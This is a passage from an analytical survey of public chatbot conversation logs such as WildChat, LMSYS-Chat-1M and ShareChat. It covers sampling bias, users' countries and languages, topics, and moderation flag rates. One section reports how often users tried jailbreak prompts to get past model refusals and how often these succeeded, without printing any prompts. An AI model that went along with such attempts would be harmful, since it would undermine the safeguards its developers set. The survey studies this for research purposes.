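Zheng and colleagues tried to remove whole conversations that contained personal information. Their rule drops a job application with a phone number in it, whereas WildChat keeps the application and removes only the number. LMSYS-Chat-1M may therefore contain too few letters, CVs and other documents that normally include personal details. Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe, repeated and low-quality conversations so that the log would reflect what visitors typed.

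The LMSYS-Chat-1M paper states that most users were hobbyists and researchers interested in testing the latest models. It cites no survey, but some of the content supports this claim. According to the paper, the dataset may contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, two standard tests of language models. A person who pastes in an exam question with a known answer is usually checking the model. An earlier release of 33,000 arena conversations with votes also supports the claim. Its conversations averaged 1.2 rounds, compared with 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and its prompts were about a quarter shorter. People comparing models seem to have asked one short question, voted and left.

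### The arena's visitors since 2025

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how the arena separated from the project that started it and became its own site, LMArena, with over 3 million votes. By January 2026 the site had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, according to the company's announcement *LMArena Raises $150 Million to Build the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. LMSYS-Chat-1M, by comparison, was collected from 210,479 IP addresses over five months. Researchers and hobbyists could plausibly have been the majority of users then, but they are unlikely to make up most of 5 million people.

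People also now visit LMArena for more reasons. In its welcome post, LMArena tells visitors that they can use the world's leading models and that their votes influence which models companies release. Traffic rose tenfold in August 2025 after an image model code-named Nano Banana, which turned out to be Google's, went viral. Many of the newcomers presumably wanted to make pictures and had no interest in ranking models.

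The arena also resembles WildChat in offering free use of the leading commercial models, but its finances are sounder. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that the company's paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualized revenue. With that income, the company is less likely than WildChat's team to withdraw an expensive model for lack of money, so people who can't afford a subscription may come to rely on the arena.

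Published figures describe the prompts in more detail than the people who wrote them. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, classed 25.8% of prompts as coding, 11.7% as creative writing and 37.3% as "hard", with some prompts in more than one category. A coding prompt could come from a programmer with a real bug or from someone who gives every new model the same puzzle, and the categories don't separate the two. *Search Arena* (2025), which studied a version of the arena for models that search the web, reports where its 11,650 users were, and fewer than a fifth were in the United States. Their occupations and reasons for coming are unknown.

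Each row of the 140,000-conversation release is a vote, so it leaves out visitors who got a useful answer and left without voting, and a visitor who kept voting could appear many times. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session, and the longest session contained 118. LMArena counted each session only once when it calculated the category shares, which limits the effect of long sessions on the percentages above. A random sample of rows from the release would still give more weight to sessions with more votes.

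Even visitors who aren't specialists may behave differently on an arena than they do in daily life. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, notes that people may type shorter, simpler prompts there to test the models. The arena's organisers recruited partly through schools and public institutions, and they suspect that the site's emphasis on French encouraged more questions about French language and culture than people normally ask. An arena's publicity may therefore affect both who comes and what they ask.

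Regular visitors also become harsher judges over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Among 24,508 voters followed for at least a month, a given voter's chance of calling both answers bad rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. People who started voting later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues found no such trend in how often the stronger model won in 2024. A team that uses arena votes as labels can therefore compare two models judged in the same period fairly safely, but a "both are bad" vote from 2023 reflects a more lenient standard than one from 2024.

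### Publishing a conversation afterwards

ShareGPT began as a browser extension that added a share button to ChatGPT. Users who thought a finished conversation was worth showing to others could click the button to create a public page for it. ChatGPT added its own share links in 2023, which left little need for the extension. ShareGPT is poorly documented despite its influence. Zhao and colleagues and *ShareChat* cite only its web address and don't give a number of users. About half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with Vicuna, which the LMSYS team trained on the conversations people chose to share through ShareGPT.

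ShareChat draws on links that people created with the share features of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. People post such links on X, Reddit and Discord, but monitoring all those places was impractical, so the researchers searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for addresses that matched the format of share links. An automated browser opened each page and saved the conversation, and the researchers used software to remove personal details.

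A conversation entered ShareChat only if its owner created a link, the link reached a place where the archive would pick it up, and the page was available when the researchers looked for it. The archive is unlikely to find a link that someone emails to a colleague, so ShareChat leans towards conversations whose links people posted in public.

Nobody in ShareChat agreed to take part in a study. The team relied on people having made the pages public, and it had approval from an ethics board. It sees this as an advantage because WildChat's users knew before they typed that researchers might publish their words, and people who know they are being watched may behave differently. Most people in ShareChat presumably decided to publish only after they had typed, but this means they could base that decision on the chatbot's answer.

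This kind of selection has a consequence that the other two routes largely avoid. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the chance that question $x$ gets answer $y$, and $s(x,y)$ for the chance that the person then publishes the exchange. The inclusion probability of the question is

$$\pi(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, s(x,y),$$

so it depends on how the assistant answers as well as on what people ask. Suppose 10,000 people put the same riddle to ChatGPT, and it gives a ridiculous answer to 1,000 of them. If people publish 5% of the ridiculous answers and 0.1% of the sensible ones, the log will contain 50 failures and 9 successes. A researcher would see a failure rate of 85% where the real one is 10%. If a new version of the model then gets the riddle right every time, the number of published conversations falls from 59 to 10, and the riddle seems to have gone out of fashion even though as many people ask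 it as before.

The mix of assistants in ShareChat also depends on sharing habits. ChatGPT accounts for 102,740 of the 142,808 conversations, or 72%, and Claude for 946, or 0.7%. Grok has 14,415 from only 11 months, a monthly rate more than a third of ChatGPT's. Grok is built into the social network X, where posting a conversation takes little effort, so it is probably far more common in the dataset than in actual use. *ShareChat* attributes the imbalance partly to how people share and partly to how the links were found, and says it can't separate the two.

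Published conversations are longer than those from the free sites.

| Dataset | Conversations | Users | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 1,039,785 | 204,736 | 2.54 |
| WildChat-4.8M, open version | 3,199,860 | 1,833,730 | 1.61 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 210,479 | 2.02 |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | unknown | 3.51 |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | unknown | 4.62 |

WildChat's first release and LMSYS-Chat-1M count users by IP address. A long conversation is more likely to contain something worth posting, and people may also be prouder of a conversation they worked on. The average overstates the difference in length somewhat, since half of ShareChat's conversations have two rounds or fewer and a minority of very long ones raise it. Length also varies by product, from 1.4 rounds on Perplexity, which people use much like a search engine, to 5.3 on ChatGPT.

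### One question in three settings

All of these logs contain many of the same kinds of question. Zhao and colleagues took 10,000 opening prompts from each of several datasets and mapped them by meaning. WildChat's prompts covered nearly the full range of the others, including those from ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M. This is evidence about which kinds of question occur, but not about how often they occur or why people asked them.

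Zhao and colleagues give "Was Putin right to invade Ukraine?" as an example from WildChat. Someone else could type the same question on the LMSYS site, and a third person could ask ChatGPT and publish a link to the conversation.

The person on WildChat most likely wanted an answer. Someone in Russia would have particular reason to ask on a site that didn't require a name, so the question could be more common on WildChat than on ChatGPT. But WildChat logged the question regardless of how the chatbot replied. A researcher who collects every instance therefore gets a fair picture of how the model answered WildChat's visitors, even if the count is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT's users ask the question.

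On the LMSYS site, the person may have wanted to know whether a model would take sides, with no interest in what it said about the war. Many testers could settle on the same question because it shows differences between models well, so its frequency would partly measure how useful people find it as a test. The replies are again unselected in the full log, though about half would probably come from Vicuna. In a release that contains only votes, the replies would come from comparisons that visitors cared enough about to finish.

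A published link shows that somebody read the reply and thought others should see it, perhaps because it was unusually good or because it was an absurd refusal. A refusal that goes viral could lead hundreds of people to try the same question and post their own results. People might also ask a question every day that never appears in ShareChat because the answers are too dull to post.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) gives figures for political conversations in general. Zu applied the same classifier to 4.3 million conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat.

 

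| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political share of all conversations | 3.3% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| Political share of single-round conversations | 2.6% | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Political conversations in which the user takes a position | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.8% |

Political conversations and shared conversations both tend to be longer, but the second row rules out length as the main explanation for the gap. The third row is consistent with people publishing political conversations partly to express a view. Differences between products could explain some of this, since ShareChat includes Grok and Perplexity and the other two logs don't. When Zu adjusted for model type, language, length and topic, political conversations in ShareChat were still 11.8 percentage points more likely than those in WildChat to include expressive use, such as arguing for an opinion.

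The similar shares of political conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are weak evidence that 3% to 4% is normal on commercial assistants. The two logs cover different years, and people came to them for different reasons, so two unrelated biases may have produced nearly the same number. If the true share on the assistants in ShareChat was between 3.3% and 3.9%, the formula for selection bias implies that a political conversation was about six times as likely as any other to end up in ShareChat. OpenAI's published figures don't show the share for ChatGPT because they have no category for politics.

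## Sexual content, jailbreak prompts and anonymity

Jailbreak prompts make up between 1% and 2% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat when they are counted directly, and most of the material that classifiers flag in the two logs is sexual. The papers that introduced the datasets could easily give the impression that jailbreak prompts are far more common. Zhao and colleagues call WildChat's level of toxicity surprisingly high. Zheng and colleagues list 27,503 conversations with seven of their models as jailbreak "attempts", but that figure includes every conversation in which a classifier flagged something the user typed.

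### What a flag measures

A classifier flags a message that scores above a threshold. Toxicity is a matter of human judgement, and whether a model should refuse a message depends on its company's rules. A jailbreak prompt is one intended to get past a refusal.

A message can have one of these properties without the others. OpenAI's Moderation classifier, which both teams used, scored messages for sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm. It would probably flag a request for an explicit love story, which one company might allow and another forbid. It could easily miss a request for a phishing email, which most companies would want their model to refuse, because fraud isn't one of those categories. Someone can also use a jailbreak prompt just to get a rude joke.

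Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled toxicity and jailbreaking separately in *ToxicChat*. They took opening messages that visitors typed in March and April 2023 into the Vicuna demo, one of the sources of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Software set aside the messages it scored as almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. Of the 10,166 messages in the finished dataset, 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak prompts. The team treated jailbreaking as a special case of toxicity, so about three quarters of the toxic messages were not jailbreak prompts.

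They also tested OpenAI's classifier on these messages. It caught 11.7% of the toxic ones (its recall), and 84.3% of the messages it flagged were in fact toxic (its precision). These figures imply that it flagged about

$$\frac{\text{toxic share} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{7.10\% \times 0.117}{0.843} \approx 1.0\%$$

of all messages. Someone who relied on the flags would have put toxicity at 1% where people found 7%. The classifier did no better on jailbreak prompts, catching 10.5% of them. OpenAI has changed the classifier since, so the sevenfold gap doesn't carry over to other logs, but Zheng and colleagues also warn that its recall may be low.

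A flag also does not reliably predict whether a model will refuse a prompt. *RAW* reports that, among the 10% of prompts with the highest moderation scores, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11%, the November 2023 version 42% and the January 2024 version 26%. Even a single version was inconsistent, as the November model refused an identical request for a story in nine conversations and complied in one.

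According to *CourtGuard* (2026), merging the toxicity and jailbreak labels into a single safe/unsafe label can introduce systematic disagreement, especially when the model refuses a jailbreak attempt. Someone judging the user's intent would call that exchange unsafe, while someone judging the reply would call it safe.

### Flag rates in the three logs

Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's classifier on all three logs, which makes the rates comparable.

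| Log | User messages flagged | Chatbot replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |

The LMSYS figures come from a random subset of 1,000 examples. If the examples were conversations with about two user messages each, the margin of error on 3.08% is at least 0.8 percentage points. WildChat's rate is almost certainly higher than LMSYS's, but it may not be exactly double.

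How often chatbot replies are flagged depends on the models as well as the users. In April and May 2023, WildChat's chatbots produced flagged text more often than its users did. The share of flagged replies then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's 27 June model update.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a second classifier, Detoxify, on WildChat. It flagged 8.12% of user messages. At least one of the two classifiers flagged 10.46% of messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the team checked messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier missed many toxic messages that the other caught.

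The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both missed. Detoxify flagged 3.73 of the 6.05 percentage points that OpenAI's classifier flagged, or 62%. If it caught 62% of all toxic messages and raised no false alarms, the true share would be the 8.12% it flagged divided by 0.62, or about 13%. False alarms would make that estimate too high, but it would be too low if both classifiers tend to miss the same subtle messages, which seems likely.

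The 10.46% figure is not directly comparable with the 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, because only the first uses two classifiers. The rate also depends on the unit counted. Zheng and colleagues report 54,427 flagged conversations, or 5.4% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, because they count a conversation if any message in it, including the model's, was flagged.

### Jailbreak prompts and the choice of model

Many of the jailbreak prompts in WildChat are exact copies of texts that circulate online. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 occurrences of the seven most prominent. If each was in a separate conversation, they appear in 0.95% of conversations. The true share of jailbreak prompts must be somewhat higher, since this count leaves out rarer prompts and those that people wrote themselves. Lin and colleagues' figure of 1.75% covers jailbreak prompts of every kind, but it comes from a different site and only two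 weeks of data.

At most 0.6% of WildChat's IP addresses used any of the seven prompts. The user counts for the prompts add up to 1,297, which probably includes some people more than once. The most common prompt, which asks for explicit stories, occurs 3,903 times but comes from only 211 users, who used it more than 18 times each on average.

Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak prompt as successful if either classifier flagged the reply. By that measure, about half of the 9,845 succeeded, with rates from 16% to 71% depending on the prompt. The measure suits sexual requests better than others, because calmly worded dangerous instructions might not be flagged and would then count as a failure.

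In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of conversations with flagged messages varied greatly between models.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
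| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The third column shows what Zheng and colleagues call "attempts", a word that fits GPT-4 better than Vicuna, which had no safety training. Vicuna-33B usually didn't refuse requests for explicit stories, so users had little reason to use jailbreak prompts to get them. Sexual content accounts for 6,279 of the 6,721 Vicuna-33B conversations with a flagged reply.

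Visitors probably chose Vicuna-33B for this purpose. When the site picked the models at random, opening messages should have been about equally likely to be flagged whichever model received them. The sevenfold gap between the two Vicuna models must therefore come mostly from conversations in which visitors chose the model, or from what they typed after its first reply. Compliance can't be the whole attraction, because Alpaca had no safety training either and its rate was under 5%. Vicuna-33B was larger than the other two models and presumably wrote better stories.

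Later messages probably widened the gap. For about half of the models that *RAW* could measure precisely, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. More of these conversations therefore continue when the model complies, and each further message may be flagged too. A few very active visitors could also account for much of the Vicuna-33B figure.

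### Mostly sexual content

Sexual content makes up 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged in WildChat. Flagged content in the LMSYS log is more mixed. Of the 54,427 flagged conversations, 62% contain sexual content, 39% harassment, 17% violence and 7% hate, and some fall into several categories. Self-harm appears in 863, or 1.6% of the flagged conversations and fewer than one in a thousand of all conversations in the log. Some of the 1,000 self-harm messages that Zheng and colleagues used for training must therefore come from the same conversation.

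The measured mix of toxic content depends partly on the classifier. Detoxify, which has separate categories for insults and obscenity, marked 2.80% of WildChat as insulting and 4.81% as sexually explicit. OpenAI's classifier marked 0.70% as harassment and 5.93% as sexual. Sexual content is the most common category under both, but insults account for much more of the flagged content under Detoxify than harassment does under OpenAI's classifier.

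Probably fewer people want sexual content than its share of conversations suggests. Mireshghallah and colleagues note that WildChat users who ask for erotic stories often do so repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues found that power users dominate the fiction in WildChat, and that some asked for variations on one story for months.

OpenAI's classifier marked 0.08% of ShareGPT as sexual, about one seventieth of the rate in WildChat. ChatGPT users may have asked for less sexual content than WildChat users did, but few people would publish an erotic story they had requested, so ShareGPT's rate would be low even if such requests were common.

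### Flagged conversations and the public release

LMSYS-Chat-1M still contains its flagged conversations, but the open version of WildChat-4.8M does not. *RAW* used the restricted-access full version, which includes them. If the 4.8 million in the name is the size of the full version, the open one is missing about a third of the conversations.

With those conversations removed, WildChat no longer looks unusually sexual. Hicke and Tomlinson used the same classifier to sort conversations from Bing Copilot and the open version of WildChat-4.8M into 30 subjects, including "adult", which covers searching for, consuming or producing pornography.

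| Days on which the user was active | Adult share, Bing Copilot | Adult share, WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 11–25 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 26 or more | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Among occasional users, the share of adult content is lower in WildChat than in Bing Copilot. WildChat's 0.4% includes only conversations that remained after the flagged ones were removed, so it provides little evidence of what its visitors wanted. Researchers who used the open version to measure how often people ask chatbots for sexual content would be counting only the requests the filter missed.

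The adult label also misses some sexual content in both datasets, because each conversation gets only one subject and an erotic story could be labeled creative writing. Creative writing makes up 21.6% of conversations for WildChat's occasional users and 3.5% for Copilot's, so the label probably misses more sexual content in WildChat.

Bing Copilot's 0.6% is still useful because outsiders can rarely measure rates in commercial traffic. OpenAI's classifier flagged about 5.4% of user messages in WildChat's first release as sexual, nine times the Copilot figure. This comparison is rough, because the WildChat figure counts messages, the Copilot figure counts conversations, and the classifiers differ. But the gap is large enough that WildChat before filtering probably contains a higher share of sexual content than Copilot's traffic, while ShareGPT probably contains a lower share.

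### Anonymity, price and penalties

Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity explains the flagged content, citing a discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Ai2 gives a similar explanation on the project page. Unlike ChatGPT subscribers, WildChat visitors also paid nothing and had no account to lose, so the flag rate alone can't show which difference mattered.

Price is probably the weakest explanation, since most of the conversations were with GPT-3.5, which was also free on ChatGPT. If people with sexual requests came mainly for free GPT-4, the share of flagged user messages should have dropped during the months in 2023 when GPT-4 was suspended. Someone with the unfiltered conversations could check this, because the log records dates and models.

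Anonymity is a better-supported explanation, but an incomplete one. The LMSYS site was also free and required no registration, yet its flag rate was about half of WildChat's. This may be because its visitors were interested in testing models, or because most of the models it offered wrote less well.

Whatever drew people with sexual requests to WildChat doesn't seem to have drawn people with medical questions. If anonymity attracted private subjects in general, health questions should also be unusually common there. Hicke and Tomlinson put health and medicine at 4.7% for WildChat's occasional users and 6.5% for Copilot's. WildChat's large amounts of code and fiction push down every other share, but without those two subjects, health is about 7% in both datasets.

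WildChat users revealed a good deal about themselves. Mireshghallah and colleagues used a commercial tool to check 5,000 English conversations, one per IP address, for personal information. The tool found some in more than 70%, even though Zhao and colleagues had already run software to remove it. Personal information appeared in 48% of translation requests, for example, where people had pasted in whole messages. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on a sensitive topic that these tools aren't designed to detect, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

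The 70% figure overstates how much people confided. Names of people and organisations made up most of the detections, and many of the names belonged to characters in stories. The tool also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. Some disclosures were serious, though, including a real passport number and emails about business deals. ShareGPT contained a similar mix of personal information, even though its users had accounts and chose to publish, so people seem to type such details even when the service isn't anonymous.

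The absence of penalties is the explanation that best fits the evidence. A ChatGPT user who keeps asking for forbidden material risks losing their account. WildChat sent visitors' requests to OpenAI through the researchers' own access, so visitors risked very little. This would attract people whose requests break the rules, but not people with private questions that are allowed, such as one about a rash. The effect is hard to separate from that of anonymity, because a company can't easily punish someone it can't identify.

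Visitors' behaviour after a refusal is consistent with this explanation. *RAW* examined risky conversations with GPT-3.5 in the full version of WildChat-4.8M. Of the replies users sent after a refusal, 78% repeated the request or pushed it further. Jailbreak tactics appeared in 17.3% of replies to a refusal and 4.6% of replies to an answer. People may be just as persistent on ChatGPT, and without comparable figures from a service that suspends accounts, the evidence for missing penalties as the explanation remains circumstantial.

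## Language, country and technical skill

Many of WildChat's visitors lived in countries where OpenAI didn't let people open ChatGPT accounts. They don't fit the usual description of people in public chat logs as English speakers with technical skills. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, for example, call WildChat's users technically sophisticated and often English-speaking. The "English-speaking" part fits ShareGPT well, LMSYS-Chat-1M fairly well and WildChat badly. Many WildChat visitors may have had technical skills, but those skills are a poor guide to what they asked.

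### English and other languages

Zhao and colleagues compared the languages in the three logs by counting turns, each made up of a user message and the chatbot's reply.

| Log | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | French | German | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
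| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 14.7% |

Sharing habits alone probably can't explain ShareGPT's figures. Russian accounts for 0.00% of the log's roughly 330,000 turns after rounding, which is at most 16 turns, while French has more than 6,000. Whoever assembled this copy may have filtered it by language. If so, the 92% figure is weak evidence about the people who shared their conversations.

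Portuguese probably accounts for a good part of "other" in LMSYS-Chat-1M, since Zheng and colleagues list it as the second most common language after English.

WildChat's language mix looks closest to ChatGPT's. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly wrote in a language other than English. But the leading languages after English were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, whereas WildChat's are Chinese and Russian. The units also differ, because OpenAI assigns each user only the language they use most. Someone who sends 60 messages in English and 40 in Hindi counts as an English user, so the figures leave out their Hindi messages.

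### Visitors from countries OpenAI didn't serve

Russia supplied 15.6% of WildChat's IP addresses, mainland China 10.0% and Hong Kong 4.6%. OpenAI appears to have excluded all three throughout the first release's collection period, April 2023 to April 2024. Two months before collection began, The Jakarta Post's *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options* (2023) reported that people in mainland China, Hong Kong, Iran, Russia and parts of Africa could not sign up.

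Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) listed China and Russia as unsupported. Wency Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that ChatGPT also remained officially unavailable in Hong Kong. OpenAI's current list, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, includes none of the three.

If the target traffic is ChatGPT's, these visitors are overcoverage in a stronger sense than the rest of WildChat. Unlike a visitor in Canada, who can represent a Canadian ChatGPT user with the same question, a visitor in Moscow has few ChatGPT users to represent. Some people do get around the restrictions. Chen mentions third-party apps and virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country. ChatGPT's traffic therefore includes some users in China, presumably recorded under the wrong country.

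Much of WildChat's apparent resemblance to ChatGPT depends on this overcoverage. Without its Chinese and Russian turns, WildChat would be about 71% English. That is a rough upper estimate of the English share if a researcher dropped the three places, since some of the Chinese and Russian turns came from elsewhere and some of the English turns came from those places.

A different mix of countries would also change the topics. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified conversations from WildChat-4.8M users who had at least ten conversations. Images and other media were the topic of 41.9% of the conversations from China and 43.2% of those from Hong Kong, but 2.0% of those from India.

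A researcher who wants to remove this overcoverage should filter by country, because filtering by language would also discard Chinese speakers in Taiwan and Singapore, where OpenAI does offer ChatGPT. WildChat records a country for each conversation, but the LMSYS release has only a language tag, so researchers can't filter it by country.

Later collection didn't remove the problem. In July 2024 OpenAI began to block unsupported countries more strictly from its API, which lets other developers' software use its models. WildChat's visitors reached the API through the researchers' own service, so the change probably didn't shut them out. It may even have brought WildChat new visitors whose usual third-party apps had stopped working. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella count 586,027 conversations from Russia, China and Hong Kong in WildChat-4.8M, or about 18% of the open version.

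### Countries that are nearly missing

The largest visible gap in WildChat-4.8M is India, which has 62,804 conversations, or about 2.0% of the open version. Brazil has 57,702, or about 1.8%. Nigeria and Indonesia are outside the top 20 countries, so each has fewer than 27,708 conversations, or less than 0.9%.

According to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*, India had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in early 2026. That is 12.5%, about six times India's share of WildChat conversations. The first figure is for users in 2026 and the second is for conversations from 2023–2025, but those differences are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

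Statista's *Distribution of ChatGPT web page (chat.openai.com) worldwide traffic* gives estimates from January 2024, while WildChat was running. The United States produced almost a fifth of visits to ChatGPT's website. India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom, Spain and Canada together produced over 36%. In WildChat-4.8M, about 30% of conversations come from the United States and between 13% and 15% from those eight countries. Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada account for more than half of the eight countries' share. Website visits presumably leave out the phone app, so the true gap may be larger for countries where most people go online by phone.

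The map in OpenAI's Signals data ranks countries by messages per person, so it doesn't show how many messages each country sends or how far apart the countries are. India could rank low on that measure and still send more messages than almost any other country. The ranking does show changes over time. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania were catching up with early adopters, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rising fastest. A log that ended in July 2025 will therefore match ChatGPT's users less well over time.

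A log can contain many conversations from a country and still cover it poorly. WildChat-4.8M has more conversations from Vietnam than from India, but 258 frequent users sent 79% of Vietnam's conversations, while 577 frequent users sent 28% of India's.

Language is a poor proxy for country when users' locations are unknown. Many people in India and Nigeria write to chatbots in English, so the 78% English share in LMSYS-Chat-1M could include many or few users from those countries.

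### Technical people and technical questions

The best evidence that LMSYS-Chat-1M is technical is an analysis of its topics. Zheng and colleagues took 100,000 random English conversations and dropped prompts shorter than 32 or longer than 1,536 characters. They grouped the remaining prompts by meaning into 20 clusters and had GPT-4 summarise the 100 prompts nearest the centre of each.

Five of the 20 clusters concern coding and software. Zheng and colleagues say these make up most of the questions, which could be true only if the five were on average more than three times as large as the other 15. Describing coding as the log's largest theme is safer.

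The topic shares also depend on the method. Each follow-up message counted as a separate prompt, so long debugging sessions raised coding's share. The length limit lowered it by removing questions with a lot of pasted code. Zheng and colleagues also found two clusters of near-identical prompts, possibly from scripts, and they warn that the topic shares might not reflect real use.

The amount of coding in a log also depends on when the log was collected. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Rand Fishkin that put programming at 30% of ChatGPT use. If that figure was roughly right, a large share of coding in a log from the same year partly reflects how people generally used chatbots then, and doesn't necessarily mean the site's visitors were unusual.

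The 1,000 WildChat conversations that Zhao and colleagues classified give the following shares for opening messages in English.

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Assisting or creative writing | 61.9% |
| Analysis or decision explanation | 13.6% |
| Coding | 6.7% |
| Factual information | 6.3% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 6.1% |

The first category combines creative writing with help on the user's own writing, so the 61.9% does not measure fiction alone. The coding figure is less ambiguous. Even if only half of the sample was in English, sampling error would be about two percentage points, so coding would still be below 10%.

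The low coding share doesn't show that Ai2 is wrong about who visited the site, because a person's occupation and the subject of their question are different variables. Write $d$ for the share of conversations that come from developers, $a$ for the share of those that concern code, and $b$ for the share of everyone else's that do. The coding share of the log is then

$$c = d\,a + (1-d)\,b.$$

The coding share alone doesn't show how many of the conversations come from developers. Even if only developers ask about code, the observed 6.7% could mean that they have 80% of the conversations and ask about code in 8.4% of them, or that they have 10% of the conversations and ask about code in 67% of them.

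Developers who already had a coding assistant at work may have used WildChat for other things. Using the site took little skill once someone had found it, because visitors just typed into a box and clicked a button labelled "Run".

The mix of topics in WildChat also varies by country. Among the frequent users that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sampled from WildChat-4.8M, programming made up 34.4% of Indian users' conversations, and fiction made up 40.2% of British users' conversations. In the chat histories that Indian users donated, programming made up 7.6%. Describing WildChat's visitors as technical may therefore be fair for those from India but misleading for those from Britain.

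Whether a log is too technical also depends on the traffic it is meant to represent. Anthropic put software tasks at 45.2% of classified Claude use in India in November 2025, the highest share of any country. The categories differ from those used for WildChat, but even WildChat's Indian conversations might contain too little code to represent Claude's Indian users.

ShareGPT has no comparable breakdown of users or topics. Its early users had to install a browser extension, which suggests they were somewhat comfortable with software but does not indicate their occupations.

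### WildChat's Australian users

In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's published questions to classify the 37,845 conversations in WildChat-4.8M with Australia as the recorded country. They then compared the results with OpenAI's worldwide figures.

| | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Doing | 74.8% | 39.8% |
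| Asking | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Expressing | 11.3% | 18.1% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Technical help was 9.0%, only slightly above OpenAI's figure, and programming alone was 6.1%. These visitors stand out for asking the chatbot to produce things, mostly things other than code.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the results may reflect a local profile, in which Australians use ChatGPT heavily for work and practical tasks. Their comparison with other countries suggests that WildChat is part of the cause. They classified 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries and found work shares of 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China, all above OpenAI's worldwide 37.3%. Comparing Australians on WildChat with Australians on ChatGPT would separate the effect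 of the country from that of the dataset.

Ma and colleagues warn that the comparison is descriptive, because the datasets differ in period, users and procedure. They relied on OpenAI's earlier validation of the questions used to label work, intent and topic, and didn't check the resulting labels against human judgement. Some labels look doubtful. For example, the classifier marked 80% of practical guidance as work, although that topic includes health, fitness and hobbies.

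The mix of topics also changed greatly over time, which the averages don't show. Self-expression, which covers chitchat, personal reflection and role play, was generally below 10% of conversations in 2023 and most of 2024. It reached 13.7% in December 2024, 34.0% in January 2025 and 60.1% in June 2025. Across the whole period, 94.7% of self-expression conversations were unrelated to work. If that was also true in June 2025, at most 43% of that month's conversations were work-related, far below the 61.1% average.

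Ma and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the surge, including growing familiarity with the chatbot and changes in the models. Familiarity seems an unlikely cause, because users in the log averaged fewer than two conversations each and the share more than doubled in a single month. A few heavy users or a script could easily have produced such a jump.

Conversations about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96 rounds, while greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05. If the surge consisted mostly of greetings, it would reflect people or programs sending "hello" and leaving, and would not be evidence that Australians were confiding in a chatbot. Ma and colleagues don't report how many users produced the surge, but the hashed IP addresses would allow a rough estimate.

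### What language detection misses

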